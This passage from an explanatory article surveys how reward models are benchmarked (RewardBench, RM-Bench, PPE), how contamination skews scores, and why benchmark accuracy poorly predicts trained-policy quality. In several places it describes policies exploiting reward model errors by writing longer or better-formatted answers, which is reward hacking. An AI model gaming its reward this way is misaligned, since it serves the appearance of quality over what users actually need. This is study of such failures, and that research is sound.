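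The rejected responses need not be harmful, either. Most recent chatbots refused the requests, so the researchers had to get many of the compliant responses by using models with weak safeguards or instructing other models to comply. For requests about private information, such as a famous person's home address, they asked for random details instead of real ones. The test set counts such a response as wrong because it complies, even though nobody could use the address. A high safety score therefore shows that a reward model prefers refusals to compliant responses for requests in the categories Ai2 selected. It doesn't show that the reward model can recognise harmful content in an answer to an innocent question, or that it prefers a thoughtful refusal to a curt one.

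### Style and human votes

RM-Bench (2024) addresses the problem that good responses often also look better. It draws on the prompts in RewardBench. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 programming samples in RM-Bench, each at three levels of difficulty. In the easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or better formatted. In the normal ones, both responses have the same style, and in the hard ones, the wrong response looks better.

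*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports results by difficulty. Here they are for three reward models, alongside the RewardBench scores from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

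The LDL model has the highest RewardBench score of the three, but in the hard comparisons it chose the wrong, better-looking response more than half the time. When style favored neither response, it was about as accurate as the InternLM model, which scored almost five points lower on RewardBench. Much of the LDL model's lead on RewardBench may therefore come from rewarding style.

The makers of the test sets described so far decided which responses were correct. For the first part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), described in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues instead used votes from users. They took 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two chatbots and vote for one. The answers come from 20 leading models of the time and cover over 121 languages. The second part has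 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers and 32 responses to each prompt, 81,760 in all, so researchers can simulate best-of-n sampling with different values of n. Frick and colleagues also compared reward models' scores on PPE with the quality of chatbots trained with those reward models.

Real users' votes supply the labels for the first part of PPE, but those votes include the noise and differences in taste that limit ordinary preference data. The second part has firm labels, but Malik and colleagues point out that its prompts come from five well-known tests, including the mathematics test MATH and the science test GPQA, so models may have seen them before.

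Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on all these sets. They had deliberately spoiled three of the models by training them on reversed labels. One of these scored 41% on RewardBench 2, while the unspoiled models scored between 50% and 73%. On the human votes it scored 62%, within two points of the best model, so it was hard to tell a spoiled reward model from a good one by its score on the votes.

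Across the 17 models, scores on the human votes and on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89. Much of that correlation comes from the three spoiled models, two of which did badly on everything, and without them it drops to about 0.46. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, cites a technical report that found a correlation of only 0.03 between the same two tests for another group of reward models. A developer choosing between reasonably good reward models could therefore get a different answer from each test.

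### Scalar reward models and prompted judges

A scalar reward model outputs a number, but testers can also use an ordinary chatbot as a judge by asking it which response is best. Malik and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four responses shown together and, separately, to rate each response on its own from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, so a two-way tie for first place earned half a point, a three-way tie a third and a four-way tie a quarter. The researchers reported the higher of each judge's two scores, which gave judges a small advantage over scalar models.

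The table below lists the leading judge and the leading scalar model from Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, followed by two of the strongest entries in *Open Rubric System* (February 2026). OpenRS is that paper's own method, in which the judge compares responses using a rubric, a list of criteria adapted to those responses.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
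|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| OpenRS with DeepSeek-V3.2 | judge | 85.8 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 92.6 | 81.2 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

The averages within each pair are close, but the judges do better in mathematics, where it helps to work through the problem before deciding, and the scalar models do better on safety and focus. Part of the safety gap in the 2025 results may be an artefact, because the companies' own filters may have blocked some requests before the judge could answer. All four scored lowest on following precise instructions.

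A more general chatbot is not necessarily a better judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7 in the same 2025 table, almost ten points below the smaller Flash. Judges with similar averages can also differ greatly in individual categories. OpenRS averaged 85.7 with gpt-oss-120b, almost the same as with DeepSeek-V3.2, but scored 94.8 on safety and only 77.7 on focus. A developer interested in harmlessness would have good reason to prefer the gpt-oss-120b version, but couldn't tell this from the average alone.

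The models in these comparisons differ in size as well as method. *Open Rubric System* also reports results for a scalar model and a judge that both started from Qwen3-8B, and the scalar model scored higher, 78.2 to 75.1. The judge scored 26.9 on precise instructions, barely better than guessing. Scalar models also need much less computation to run. Wang notes that scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating a single token, whereas a reasoning model used as a judge may generate thousands.

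Published averages aren't always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, averages over five domains instead of six. It drops the Ties domain because its judges have to choose a single best response, and it sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain for developing its method.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

A reward model can score well on a public test set because its training data contained the questions. In 2024, Nathan Lambert found that several top models on RewardBench had been trained on a set of preference pairs, published by the company Skywork, that overlapped with the test. He listed the matches in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, published under his username, natolambert. His script looked for prompts in the two sets that shared a run of at least seven words. It found 233 matches for the 447 mathematics pairs,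 297 for the 984 code pairs and 63 for the 200 pairs in the Ai2 refusal collection.

These counts probably overestimate the number of leaked questions. The script searched the sources within the Skywork data one at a time, so it could count the same test prompt more than once. It could also match on stock phrases, since one such as "I want you to act as a" is already seven or eight words long. The script compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that the reward model had seen the test's responses or labels. An overlap of this size still makes the mathematics scores suspect.

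The leak was apparently an accident. Part of the Skywork data came from Magpie, a method in which a language model generates the prompts itself. Lambert guesses that Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model on some of the test prompts, and that the model then reproduced them. If so, a developer could contaminate a reward model without copying from a test set. Lambert flagged the affected models on the leaderboard and published a cleaned version of the data.

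Developers may keep whichever training data raises a benchmark score, even if none of it contains test questions. Malik and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing scores on the old and new test sets, both for outside reward models and for models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either set. The two scores correlated less closely for the outside models, which the researchers read as a sign that developers may have tuned to the first RewardBench.

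For example, the LDL model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and 72.5 on RewardBench 2. One of Ai2's own models scored 72.6 on the new test but only 88.9 on the old one, so the LDL model's six-point lead on the old test brought no advantage on fresh prompts. A more innocent explanation for the weaker correlation is that outside models use more varied methods and data than a single laboratory's, and the leaders among them have very similar RewardBench scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Ai2's three spoiled models widen the range of its own scores, but this matters less than it did for the human votes, since the correlation between the two test sets is 0.97 with them and about 0.91 without them.

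Wang devised a test that does not require the training data. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another public test set, end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. He removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which response is correct, and retested five Skywork models. Four scored 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points lower. The fifth, trained on 40 million preference pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. It made 21 more errors on the 154 questions, while the others each made seven to nine more. Wang concludes that the model had overfitted to the format of the test but doesn't claim to have proved contamination. Skywork had not released the training data that could settle the question.

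The Skywork model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 is a related model trained on less data, and it lost only 4.6 points. Skywork had also published its report on the model by early July 2025, about a month after RewardBench 2 came out, which left little time to tune to the new prompts. Its lead over the older scalar models is therefore more likely to be real than a similar lead on the older tests. RewardBench 2 will offer less protection against such tuning over time, because Ai2 has published all the prompts and responses. Wang proposes keeping some test sets private and labelling reward models by whether their developers disclose the training data.

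## Whether higher accuracy gives a better chatbot

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy because accuracy is quick to measure. Malik and colleagues report that a typical reward model with eight billion parameters completes RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes. Finding the best reward model directly would require training a policy with each one and testing all the policies. Accuracy can replace this slower comparison only if more accurate reward models usually produce better policies, and several groups have tested whether they do.

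### Choosing among 16 responses

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to check because it requires no training. Malik and colleagues took questions from seven standard tests covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, general chat and following instructions. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small Ai2 model that can follow instructions but has had no preference training, wrote 16 responses to each question. The researchers scored the responses with 113 reward models. For each reward model, they graded the highest-scoring response to each question as if it were the chatbot's only answer.

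The reward models' averages on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. Scores in the factuality domain correlated most strongly with the average result, and scores in the math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming particularly well.

Most developers would probably see a weaker correlation. The researchers also tried stronger chatbots as the source of the responses, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the reward model's choice mattered less. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Across the 17 reward models for which Malik and colleagues list individual results, the correlation is 0.91, but it drops to 0.65 without the three that they spoiled with reversed labels.

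### Training with PPO

The researchers then used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. These are seven of the 17 results:

| Reward model built from | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
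|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, less suitable settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |

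Nine of the unspoiled reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and were trained on the same kind of prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better policies.

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet they worked poorly for training the policy. The one that scored 72.6 raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, less than one of the spoiled reward models did. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are also closely related, since they share the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers avoided reward models with a different tokenizer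 (the part that splits text into tokens), so the experiment does not show how reward models from less closely related families would perform.

Two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute these scores to the prompts, which differed from those used in PPO. But the Skywork collection also has different responses and labels, and fewer than a third as many pairs, so the prompts may not fully explain the scores.

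The benchmark and PPO scores correlate at 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but at -0.72 without the three spoiled ones. The negative figure comes mainly from the mismatched Llama models at the top of the benchmark, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Still, a developer who picked the highest-scoring reward model would have ended up with one of the worst policies. The researchers found the same pattern with several other test sets, including the first RewardBench. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

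The levelling-off may partly result from how they reported the scores. For each reward model, they used the best checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the policy) from runs with various settings. A policy that improved and then got worse would therefore be scored at its peak, and the scores would not show whether some reward models could be used safely for longer training than others.

### Policy regret

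In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how much quality a policy loses when it learns from an imperfect reward model. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Since nobody can observe the true reward, they used each model in turn as the "golden" stand-in for it and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised the policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

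They define the loss as policy regret. Write J for the average true reward of a policy's responses. Then

```
regret = (J_best - J_policy) / (J_best - J_worst)
```

where J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the starting policy. A regret of 0 means that the policy is as good as it could be, and 1 means that it is as bad as it could be.

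Nobody knows the best possible policy for a language model either, so the researchers estimated regret with a quantity they could compute:

```
normalised drop ratio = (J_policy - J_start) / (J_golden - J_start)
```

J_golden is the average score of a policy that they optimised in the same way, but with the golden reward model. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy from the golden reward model 3.0 and the policy from a substitute 2.5. The ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, so the substitute gave three quarters of the improvement that the golden reward model did. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less regret, and a negative one means that the policy ended up worse than it started.

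Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. The researchers expected a weaker link for PPO because it changes the policy more and is less stable. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give policies with quite different regret.

When choosing a reward model, it is more useful to know how good a policy the most accurate one gives. Wen and colleagues averaged 1/rank for that policy, which is 1 if it is always the best and 0.5 if always second. A random choice among nine would average about 0.31. The most accurate reward model averaged 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO, so picking it was clearly better than guessing but often did not give the best policy.

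They also looked for better ways to test a reward model. The most informative test pairs for PPO combined a very good response with a middling one, while the most informative pairs for best-of-n sampling combined a middling response with a poor one. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. The result also suggests that test sets full of obviously bad responses are less useful for choosing a reward model for PPO.

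Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on other models' responses can mislead, which suggests generating the test responses with the model that will become the policy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, doing so raised the rank correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered it for best-of-n sampling from 0.75 to 0.64. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised both correlations slightly. Calibration error was almost unrelated to regret, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO.

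The experiment probably overstates how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the chatbot trained with it. Flipping labels at random produces reward models that differ mainly in how much noise they learned from. Real reward models also differ in their systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly, and a policy can learn to exploit such errors. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate tests would be.

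### Votes from users

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of the nine sets of pairs.

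They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models for comparison. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were judging. The policy from Athene-RM-70B came first of the nine with a score of 1216, and the one from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward came last with 1172. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, a 44-point gap means people prefer the higher-scoring policy about 56% of the time. The starting model scored 1178, slightly higher than four of the nine policies trained from it, though these differences are within the margin of error.

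Accuracy on the human votes in the researchers' own test set best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by roughly its weakest category of prompts instead of its average. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. Accuracy on questions with verifiable answers predicted the scores less well, and mathematics was the most predictive subject among them.

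Some measures similar to accuracy did not identify which reward models would produce better policies. The researchers used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots in the test data, but how closely this ranking matched the one from human votes had almost no relationship with how good the trained policy was. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly by getting their averages right, but DPO depends on its choices between individual responses. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores, perhaps because the researchers had picked only reward models that were already near the top.

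With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt category, so the highest correlations will be partly due to luck. Removing one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between average accuracy on the verifiable questions and the policies' scores from about 0.6 to about 0.3. Frick and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to PPO, where the policy keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score.

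Other researchers have reported positive results for their own test sets. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that scored higher on the hard chat comparisons, where the wrong response looks better, produced PPO policies that relied less on style. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that results on their test set, which covers more than 49 kinds of real-world request, correlated positively with performance on later tasks.

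*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports more mixed results from training a 7B policy. RewardBench was a useful guide overall, but a higher score did not always give a better policy, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on a test of difficult user requests. Size is not a dependable guide either, since the 340B reward model came last in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

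### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out their reasons before they choose a response. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three test sets. The researchers then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

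The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for a bad reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and one response is sympathetic while the other is cold and clinical. A judge may correctly prefer the sympathetic one but give its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

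To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair and compare the judge's reasons with it. They call a verdict spuriously correct if it picks the right response but its reasons miss the main point of the reference. On the three test sets, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, against 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. A second measure, the fidelity score, counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

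```
fidelity score = accuracy × (1 - share of correct verdicts that are spurious)
```

RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of one test set, but 59.0% of those verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity score was 30.6%.

Their remedy is to train the judge on its reasons as well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a judge gets a reward of 1 for each correct choice. In R-Align, it gets the reward only if another language model also accepts its reasons as consistent with the reference. Lai and colleagues trained judges both ways and used them to train the Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 beforehand:

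| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Spurious share | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 82.7 | 24.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for choices | 89.2 | 25.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 89.8 | 21.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 87.9 | 20.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for choices | 88.1 | 29.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for choices and reasons | 92.0 | 14.6 | 61.7 |

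The accuracies are higher than usual for RewardBench 2 because the researchers split each set of four responses into pairs. Rewarding the smaller judge for its choices alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. Rewarding the judge for its reasons as well gave the best policy at both sizes.

Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlates with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test set, while the fidelity score correlates at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. For the six judges in the table, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but accuracy looks much more useful than it does in the published figures.

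The collapse may also have happened because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same series as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a close match between reward model and policy can matter more than accuracy. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, so a judge that reasons differently but validly could lose marks. The researchers acknowledge this last problem but think it is small in practice, because several other strong models had low spurious shares.

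*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a different correction to accuracy, which accounts for how much each wrong ranking would harm training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the corrected measures usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

### Whether the results apply to harmlessness

Most of these experiments measured general skills. None of the seven tests in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment was for safety, nor were any of the eight that Lai and colleagues used for their policies. Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from their data. A reward model could therefore do well in all three experiments even if a chatbot trained with it helps with dangerous requests.

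Wen and colleagues came closest to testing harmlessness, because they analysed the safety prompts in RewardBench separately. The rank correlation between accuracy on the safety pairs and the policies' results on safety prompts was 0.69 for best-of-n sampling and 0.53 for PPO. But the researchers used the golden reward model to judge the responses and did not check whether the policies produced anything harmful. Accuracy on the Chat Hard pairs, which have nothing to do with safety, predicted the safety results about equally well, at 0.71 and 0.52. We would expect this if the ten reward models differed mainly in overall noise. These results give little information about a reward model that is good at general chat but poor at recognising harm.

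Malik, Wen, Frick, Lai and their colleagues all used policies of about eight billion parameters. A larger policy might be better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes, so accuracy could be a poorer guide to the quality of the much larger chatbots that companies offer to the public.

A direct test for harmlessness would train a policy with each of many reward models, attack each policy the same way, and compare the attack success rates with the reward models' accuracy on safety pairs. It would also have to measure over-refusal, which the safety domain of RewardBench 2 can't detect.

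## Why an accurate reward model can still train badly

Accuracy measures whether a reward model puts responses in the right order. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are and on how the reward model scores the policy's own responses, including unusual ones the policy may write after long training. A reward model can have excellent accuracy and still fail in either of these respects.

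### Reward variance

Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average scores for their prompt more likely and the others less likely, so the policy barely changes if all the scores are nearly the same. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores by the reward variance:

```
reward variance = average of (r(response) - average r)²
                = 1/2 × average of (r(A) - r(B))²
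```

The averages are over the policy's responses to one prompt, and A and B are two such responses, drawn independently. Responses that the policy almost never generates have little effect on these averages. A reward model could therefore score an excellent answer far above a terrible one and still have a low reward variance, if the policy almost never generates either.

Suppose that a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and that A is truly better than B, and B better than C. One reward model ranks all three correctly but with tiny gaps. Another ranks B and C the wrong way round but puts A far ahead. The table shows the policy after one training step of the same size with each:

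| Response | Accurate model's score | Probability after one step | Less accurate model's score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 33.4% | 0.9 | 39.1% |
| B | 0.50 | 33.3% | 0.1 | 29.9% |
| C | 0.49 | 33.2% | 0.2 | 31.0% |

The step pushes the policy towards or away from each response in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its score and the average. For A, that gap is 0.01 with the accurate model and 0.5 with the less accurate one, so the push towards A is 50 times as strong with the model that is only 67% accurate. The mistake about B and C does little harm here because both become rarer. If the less accurate model had given the 0.9 to C, the policy would have moved just as quickly towards the worst response.

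Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow. Before the average reward on a prompt can rise by a given amount, training needs

```
time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(-1/3)
```

The reward variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's architecture. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores, and it does not include accuracy.

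The proof starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average reward fastest and how steep the rise is. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the reward variance is small. That alone doesn't put a bound on training time, because the gradient could grow after a few steps. Razin and colleagues therefore show that the higher derivatives, which control how quickly the gradient can change, are small too. As a result, the parameters hardly move for a long time, and the policy can't improve much by any measure during that time.

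In the example, the reward variance is 0.000067 with the accurate model and 0.127 with the other, a factor of 1,900, so the minimum time is about 12 times longer with the accurate model. The example's policy has a separate adjustable number for each response. For such policies, the researchers prove a tighter bound with the power -1/2, which makes the minimum time 44 times longer. Both proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

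The bound implies that training is slow when reward variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, showing that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The improvement is measured by the reward model's score, which may not match the true reward.

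Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and low scores, in almost any order, to the rest. Such extreme reward models may never occur in practice, and the researchers stress that accuracy is still desirable because it makes a reward model harder to exploit.

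A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose responses X and Y are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to X and another only to Y. A policy that sometimes writes X but almost never Y will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. This is one possible reason the mismatched Llama reward models at the top of RewardBench 2 trained their policies badly, though a mismatch could do harm in other ways.

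### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, the researchers used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labelled. The pairs came either from the starting policy, the small language model Pythia-2.8B, or from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. Across the five reward models, the share of prompts with on-policy pairs (those from Pythia-2.8B) ranged from 100% to 0%.

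The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This left every ranking correct but almost removed the differences between scores on those prompts. Multiplying all scores by a constant c multiplies their variance by c², so the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
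|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained a copy of the policy with each reward model and measured how much the true reward rose after one epoch, which in their software was half a pass through the prompts. The rise correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, -0.28 with on-policy accuracy and -0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the rise. In the first few epochs, the policy gained more true reward from some of the trained reward models than from ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes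 fell.

The correlations come from only six reward models, including the flattened ArmoRM. The researchers built that model to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, so it lowers the correlation for accuracy and raises the one for variance. They acknowledge that accuracy need not correlate negatively with results in other groups of reward models. The other five models rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, and the two measures correlate above 0.99 among them. The experiment therefore shows that extremely low variance can hinder training, but not whether variance is more informative than on-policy accuracy for ordinary reward models.

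The correlation of 0.83 is also the highest the researchers found between variance and the gain in true reward. In four similar comparisons with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, it was between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure had a higher correlation than variance alone in all four, at 0.29 to 0.89. The researchers attribute the low figures in one of these comparisons to its reward models having very similar variances.

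They also tried four public reward models on six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. It always produced the largest rise in its own score but never the largest rise in the true reward, and it was the least accurate of the four on each policy's own responses.

### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

These experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of the policy's other responses to the same prompt. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the result by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the scores in the group:

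```
advantage = (r(response) - group average) / group standard deviation
```

The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from a response. In the earlier example, the accurate model's scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 become advantages of 1.22, 0 and -1.22. The less accurate model's scores become 1.40, -0.84 and -0.56. The two models now push the policy towards A almost equally, but only the accurate model ranks B and C correctly. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size because it enlarges the steps on prompts where the scores vary little.

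GRPO would therefore undo most of the damage in the flattened ArmoRM, whose scores had shrunk but not changed order. Razin and colleagues didn't run that test. They ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, on three policies of about a billion parameters. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Rise in its own score | Rise in true reward |
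|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.229 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.477 | 0.080 |

On one of the three policies, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest rise in true reward. On the other two, the differences in true reward were mostly within the error margins. RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest rise in its own score on all three, but the policies didn't necessarily learn faster from it, because the same change in a policy yields more points under a reward model whose scores are further apart.

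The researchers apparently used two responses per prompt in these runs, as they did with RLOO. With only two responses, the advantages are the same size no matter how far apart the scores are, so only which response scores higher matters. The runs therefore test on-policy accuracy more than variance.

Low variance can still cause trouble under GRPO, because the division enlarges noise along with the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in the estimated gradient has a minimum proportional to

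```
noise variance / (number of responses × reward variance)
```

If scores fluctuate by 0.02 for irrelevant reasons, the accurate model in the example would often rank A, B and C wrongly, and GRPO would turn these wrong rankings into full-sized updates. The less accurate model would still put A first. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the error but takes more computation.

Another problem arises when the reward has several parts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that receive an extra reward for predicting what they will observe next. If this extra term accounts for most of the spread in rewards within a group, dividing by that spread cancels the term's coefficient, so reducing the coefficient barely weakens the term's effect. Likewise, if a developer combined a low-variance reward model with a bonus for short answers, the bonus could dominate training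 even with a small coefficient.

Under GRPO, the bound on training time no longer applies in its original form. Uniformly small gaps do not by themselves make training slow, but they can if they are small compared with the noise or with other terms in the reward.

### The policy's own responses

The Pythia-2.8B experiment also shows that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. The reward model trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's responses, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 58.7%. The one trained only on on-policy pairs was the least accurate on UltraFeedback and the most accurate on the policy's own responses. A developer with only the off-policy test would have picked the reward model that was least accurate on this policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy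 but low on-policy accuracy trained policies badly and tended to encourage them to exploit the reward models' errors.

Two responses from the same policy are often similar in quality, so they are harder to rank than one from a strong model and one from a weak model. This explains part of the gap between the two accuracies. The reversal in the order of the reward models is therefore better evidence of the effect of unfamiliar responses than the drop in accuracy is.

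This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from on-policy test responses. But their reward models differed mainly in noise, so one that did badly on one kind of response would probably do badly on the others. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward models had learned from different kinds of responses. The source of the test responses probably matters most when a developer compares reward models trained on different data, as most public ones are.

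The test prompts can also differ from those in training. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of their test prompts while leaving the policy's prompts unchanged. Accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of the PPO results, even when the rewriting kept the meaning. Paraphrasing had less effect on how well accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling.

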